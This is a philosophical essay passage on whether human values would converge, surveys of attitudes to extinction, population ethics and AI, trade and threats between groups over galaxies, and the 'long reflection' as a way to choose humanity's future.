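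But the antirealist's translation gives one shared verdict only if people's idealised preferences converge, and they may not. Suppose that after ideal reflection, Ana would give a certain future 90 out of 100 and Ben would give it 20. A realist would conclude that at least one of them is wrong. Under the translation, each score is a true report of that person's own idealised preferences, so the future has no single score. If everyone would give it 90, an antirealist could stop specifying whose preferences they mean and talk just as a realist does.

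If people's values do not converge, the surviving-and-flourishing model needs a separate estimate of flourishing for each person and may imply a different policy for each. McShea's appeal to human nature and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also need a good deal of agreement to give useful answers. Researchers cannot observe idealised values, but they can ask people what they value now and see whether their answers change when they think harder.

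### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that going from peace to the 99% war is the greater loss. He thought losing the last 1% was far worse, because those survivors could have rebuilt civilisation and had a long future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying.

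Some participants got a different version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from an 80% loss and go on to a long future. In the last, survivors would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, in a world "better than today in every conceivable way". The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad.

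| Version | British adults (1,251) | American adults (855) | Oxford students (196) | People committed to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer, but a few sentences about the future more than tripled the share of British and American adults who agreed with his own answer. Much of the disagreement between the public and the specialists therefore seems to be about what the future holds, or whether to think about it. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better also thought extinction worse.

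The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, which was about one in six of the British adults who saw the plain version and a third of the Oxford students. Those left out may include some of the people who disagree most with Parfit. Participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers were looking for.

Participants asked to imagine a future that is better "in every conceivable way" can each imagine a different one. A devout participant can picture a world where everyone has found God, while an atheist can picture one where nobody believes any more. Both can say that losing this future would be the worst part of extinction, even though each would be dismayed by the future the other imagined.

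*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans with a small online sample of 143 people in China. About two-thirds of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese participants said extinction within the next century would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either group said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

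Answers were less consistent when people were asked what to do about extinction. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first sample may have agreed more readily because they didn't have to compare extinction with other issues.

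The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. They asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same about extinction. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group, compared with 20% among those not asked about the city first. Yet both groups gave extinction about the same priority over issues such as healthcare. A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change priorities either. Perhaps participants already reasoned that way or couldn't apply the lesson to extinction. Or they may care more about helping people alive now, a preference that a lesson in arithmetic wouldn't change. The study did not examine this last possibility closely.

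### What people think about numbers and happiness

People who agree that humanity should survive may still want very different populations. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all recruited online in the United States. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some constantly feeling as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 75% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be worth having. They may have given suffering more weight than happiness, or they may only have thought torture more intense than love.

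Participants also thought that adding a happy person made the world better, and that adding an unhappy person made it worse by about as much. This counts against the idea, popular among philosophers, that most people are neutral about creating happy lives.

But they didn't always prefer more happy people. They preferred a blissful civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but one of a billion to one of ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. The average answer to the second comparison was 3.7 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. The standard deviation was 2, so answers were spread over most of the scale, and the average could include people with strong preferences in opposite directions.

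In another experiment, participants preferred a population of 4,000 at happiness level 60 to one of 6,000 at level 40, although total happiness was 240,000 in both cases. Fewer than half realised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the check questions correctly had the same preference.

Caviola and colleagues then told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think carefully. Both groups compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger, less happy population. The scores below use the same scale, so anything above 4 favours the larger population.

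| Larger population | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at level 90 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at level 70 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at level 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion people at level 50 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Thinking hard moved participants towards the total view, but they still leaned slightly towards the 1,000 people, even though the billion people have 500,000 times as much total happiness.

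Some of the intuitions also look inconsistent. Participants thought it bad to create an unhappy person, but preferred adding unhappy people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised the average. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, asked what philosophers should do with such results, and doubted that a view is right because many people hold it. If the intuitions do conflict, people would have to give some of them up under ideal reflection, and the experiments don't show whether everyone would give up the same ones.

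### What people want from advanced AI

Recent surveys about AI come closer to asking people which future they want. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of American adults support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Both organisations want stronger safeguards, so their choice of questions deserves some caution, but wording alone is unlikely to explain majorities this large.

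People's hopes for AI are also easy for others to share. Anthropic asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026) reports that about a third wanted more time, money or mental space, and about a quarter wanted better or more fulfilling work. In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, the most popular hope was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% chose (Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic Survey Reveals Public's AI Hopes and Fears*).

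Almost everything on these lists is useful for nearly any kind of life. A monk and a racing driver can both want a cure for cancer. People can also agree that there should be an off switch without agreeing on when to use it.

People agree less when they have to choose between concrete policies. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 survey of Americans, 90% rated child safety "very important" for a good future with AI. But Fathom warns that polls tend to find "areas of easy agreement" and that real preferences show up only when people face trade-offs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of policies so that researchers can work out how much each part matters to them. Preferences varied across the seven countries surveyed and with what the AI was for.

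Experts disagree about whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, a question that bears directly on the long-run future. Specialists' answers in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) leaned slightly positive overall.

### What opinion surveys can settle

Surveys can refute the claim that everyone already shares a particular view, or that a philosopher's intuition is common sense. They can also separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, as the question about a very good future did. Knowing people's current values is useful because any process of reflection has to start from them.

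Schubert and colleagues warn that their participants' answers may not be well considered. In their British and American samples, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This may be weak evidence that reflection leads people to that view, although people who do well on such tests probably differ from others in many ways.

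A few minutes of careful thought is also far less than ideal reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together. If they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People might therefore agree today only because none of them has reflected much. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, and moral realists think something might.

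### Reasons to expect convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under good conditions, discover what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought so. Some even thought that a dictator with enough time and good advice would probably work out what is best and do it.

The second requirement, that people be motivated by the good, whatever it turns out to be, is easy to overlook. Suppose someone devotes her life to fighting poverty because she believes that this does the most good. She is motivated by the good if she would switch to another cause on learning that it did more, and by fighting poverty if she would carry on regardless. Both attitudes are admirable, but only the first would let her act on a surprising moral discovery.

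People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, which is one reason for optimism. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. A hedonist and someone who values satisfied preferences would both cure malaria. But with unlimited technology, the hedonist might turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressured it to stop. Its president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

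Another reason is moral progress. Slavery is now illegal almost everywhere, and most dictatorships pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. But people today got their values from the history they are judging, so they would probably see progress wherever it had led. Values might have become less individualistic if China had industrialised first. There has also been regress by some standards. A total utilitarian could regret that American families became smaller, since the country might otherwise have more than a billion people living in prosperity. And many past reforms succeeded because the victims protested, but chickens can't protest, and designers could build digital servants that don't want to.

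AI could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, and might be better at moral philosophy than any human. That should produce more agreement, but only among people who ask AI an open question and act on the answer. Politicians usually choose advisers to help them carry out their programme, and few want to hear that the whole programme is a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people today would most often dismiss open-ended reflection on what is good as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien.

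Present behaviour offers little support for the idea that greater wealth might make people more generous. At a 5% return, the world's billionaires would earn about $800 billion a year on their $16 trillion, but they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. People with far greater fortunes might run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with a weak wish to do good could eventually spend most of their money on it. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as wanting to collect ever more galaxies or to own more than a rival.

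Patient altruists might also end up with most of the wealth because they save while others spend. But a patient person may be saving for a misguided cause, and the important decisions may come before the savings have grown much.

### Why realism and antirealism both leave doubts

MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, careful thinkers may come to agree about them, but the truth could be strange and demanding. Some philosophers hold that moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. If they are right, people may avoid learning an unwelcome truth, as some avoid lectures about charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate anyone, people may accept the truth without acting on it.

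If there are no moral facts, people would have less trouble acting on their idealised values, but there is less reason to expect those values to match. They may differ because of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", which are choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Two classical utilitarians, for example, may disagree about which kind of pleasure is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Other people may disagree about which goods matter besides pleasure and how much of one makes up for the loss of another. People also differ in how they reflect, such as whether they trust a strong intuition or a simple theory when the two conflict.

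MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Carlsmith, doubt that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens. They argue that shared human preferences are far too vague to settle all the free parameters. If the arguments or the experiences themselves favour one view, they expect many AIs and aliens to converge on it along with humans. Otherwise, they expect almost no convergence.

This argument is strongest for people who want every galaxy used in the best possible way, since even a small disagreement about the best use can lose much of the value they hope for. People with more modest ideals don't need to agree so precisely. Two families can plan a good neighbourhood together without settling what the best possible experience is. People who disagree about the ideal future can also agree widely about which futures would be disasters, such as one of universal torture.

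### A trade between galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse think deals between people who disagree are the most likely way to get a mostly-great future. Such deals require only that some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, hold the right view, want to act on it, and have something to trade.

In one example, most people want a happy and fairly familiar society, while a minority are total utilitarians. Suppose the majority controls 90% of the resources within reach and cares only about the Milky Way, while the utilitarians control 10% and care equally about all 20 billion galaxies. If they split every galaxy 90–10, the majority gets 90% of what it wants and the utilitarians get 10%. If the majority instead takes the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians take everything else, each side gets almost everything it wants.

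That deal works because the two groups want different things. Two utilitarian groups that want to fill every galaxy with different kinds of bliss have much less to offer each other. If each controls half the galaxies, each gets 50% of what it wants, and swapping galaxies changes nothing. They could do better with a hybrid good, which partly satisfies both. For example, if one group values bliss and the other wisdom, a society of blissful sages might give each group 80% of what it wants. But if the best mixture would give each only 40%, they do better keeping to their own galaxies. Groups with similar values can therefore gain less from trading with each other than with a group that wants something quite different, such as environmentalists.

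Threats could ruin even the first deal. Suppose a small faction holds 1% of the galaxies and wants to cover them with monuments to itself. If it learned that the utilitarians hate suffering, it could threaten to fill its galaxies with misery unless they met its demands. In the table, the utilitarians consider a galaxy of misery 100 times as bad as a galaxy of bliss is good. Each score is a percentage of what that group wants.

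| Outcome | Majority | Utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy split 90 to 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Trade | 100 | Almost 100 |
| Trade, and the faction builds its monuments | 100 | 99 |
| Trade, and the faction carries out its threat | 100 | −1 |
| Trade, and the utilitarians give up half their galaxies | 100 | 49.5 |

If the faction carries out its threat, the utilitarians would consider the outcome worse than an empty universe. They are better off surrendering half of what they own, so a faction that began with 1% could end up with about half the universe without hurting anyone. Cederborg found the same weakness in Bostrom's parliamentary model. The result depends on the weight given to suffering. If misery were only as bad as bliss is good, the threat would lower the utilitarians' score only from 99 to 98, and refusing would be better for them than surrendering half.

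The utilitarians could try to commit to never giving in, which would make threats pointless if everyone believed the commitment. A faction that doubted it might threaten them anyway. A legal system could ban threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would agree to such a system or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the problem in depth, and that researchers publish little about it because discussing threats may encourage people to make them.

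Trade also depends on power being spread widely. If one person in 1,000 holds the right view, a ruling council of ten people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including someone who holds it, while a random group of 10,000 almost certainly includes at least one. Majority rule could cause a different problem if voters banned something that matters enormously to a minority but hardly at all to themselves. Timing matters too, because people who are short of money might happily trade distant galaxies for health and comfort, but may want the galaxies once they are rich.

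On a view where more galaxies are always better, the prospects are poor even without threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 has suitably altruistic preferences, such people might make up about one in 100 of those whose wants keep growing with their resources. If nobody else has much use for distant galaxies, the altruists might end up with about 1% of them, and they may not agree among themselves. MacAskill used to think the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value even if humanity survived. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

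### Judging a future by how people choose it

People who disagree about what the long-run future should look like may still agree on a good way to decide. Ord and MacAskill have promoted the "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which suggests the period might last "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Ord has proposed centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

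MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) presents the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, a state from which society could steer itself towards a near-best future. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will help.

This alternative to utopian blueprints also differs from "protopianism", the approach of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much merit in protopianism but thinks it gives too little guidance when many large problems arrive together, such as when deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

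MacAskill describes a viatopia using John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. Under this proposal, we could call a society successful long before knowing how its history would end.

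The first difficulty is reaching the point where a long reflection can begin. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and that creating one is the sort of momentous decision people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. A defender can reply that some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A treaty that expires after 50 years closes off fewer options than launching a fleet of space probes that nobody can call back. But a government strong enough to stop every such launch might be hard to remove.

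*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) rejects the long reflection outright. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson doesn't particularly want to steer the distant future by present human values. If that is right, explaining the benefits of the long reflection more clearly won't persuade him, because he isn't seeking its main benefit.

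Choosing a process already involves values. Keeping options open appeals to people who are unsure what is best, but a believer who is certain that God has revealed how to live may worry that thousands of years of open debate would tempt people away from that life. Some people who prize a simple life would leave wealth and technology off the list of primary goods. Someone also has to decide who takes part, which arguments count as good, and whether digital minds get a vote.

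The best reply to disagreement about values is that people can support the same process for different reasons. For example, three groups might each give their own ideal a score of 100, the other groups' ideals 10 and an open process 60. If they fight for control and each has a one-in-three chance of winning, the expected score is 100/3 + 2 × 10/3 = 40, so all three prefer the open process. They don't have to share a theory of value or think that the process is neutral. But a group with an 80% chance of winning expects 82 from a fight, so it doesn't have this reason to compromise. The reply works only while no group is confident of winning, so anyone who wants an open process should set it up before power becomes concentrated.

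A fair process can also end badly. The specialists surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can suffer or flourish, so an honest vote after a free debate could condemn trillions of them to miserable work. This objection is serious if choosing a future is like a criminal trial, which can be fair and still convict an innocent person. It is less serious if the choice is more like a lottery, where whoever wins a fair draw is the right winner.

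On the impersonal-good account, a fair process for choosing a future can still reach the wrong result, as a trial can. The process matters because it makes a good outcome more likely, and people should keep a way to appeal the decision. Someone who holds the value-relative account could accept any result of a fair process, as in a lottery, if they most value people choosing their own future. But most people probably also care about what happens to those who had no vote, and by that standard a future in which digital minds are miserable would be a failure even if the debate that led to it was fair.

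MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia include institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That stability would protect a good process from a would-be tyrant, but it would also make a flawed process harder to repair. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that MacAskill and his movement act as "humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. People are free to reject MacAskill's ideas while they are only proposals, but they would no longer be free to do so once a government had adopted them and made them difficult to undo.
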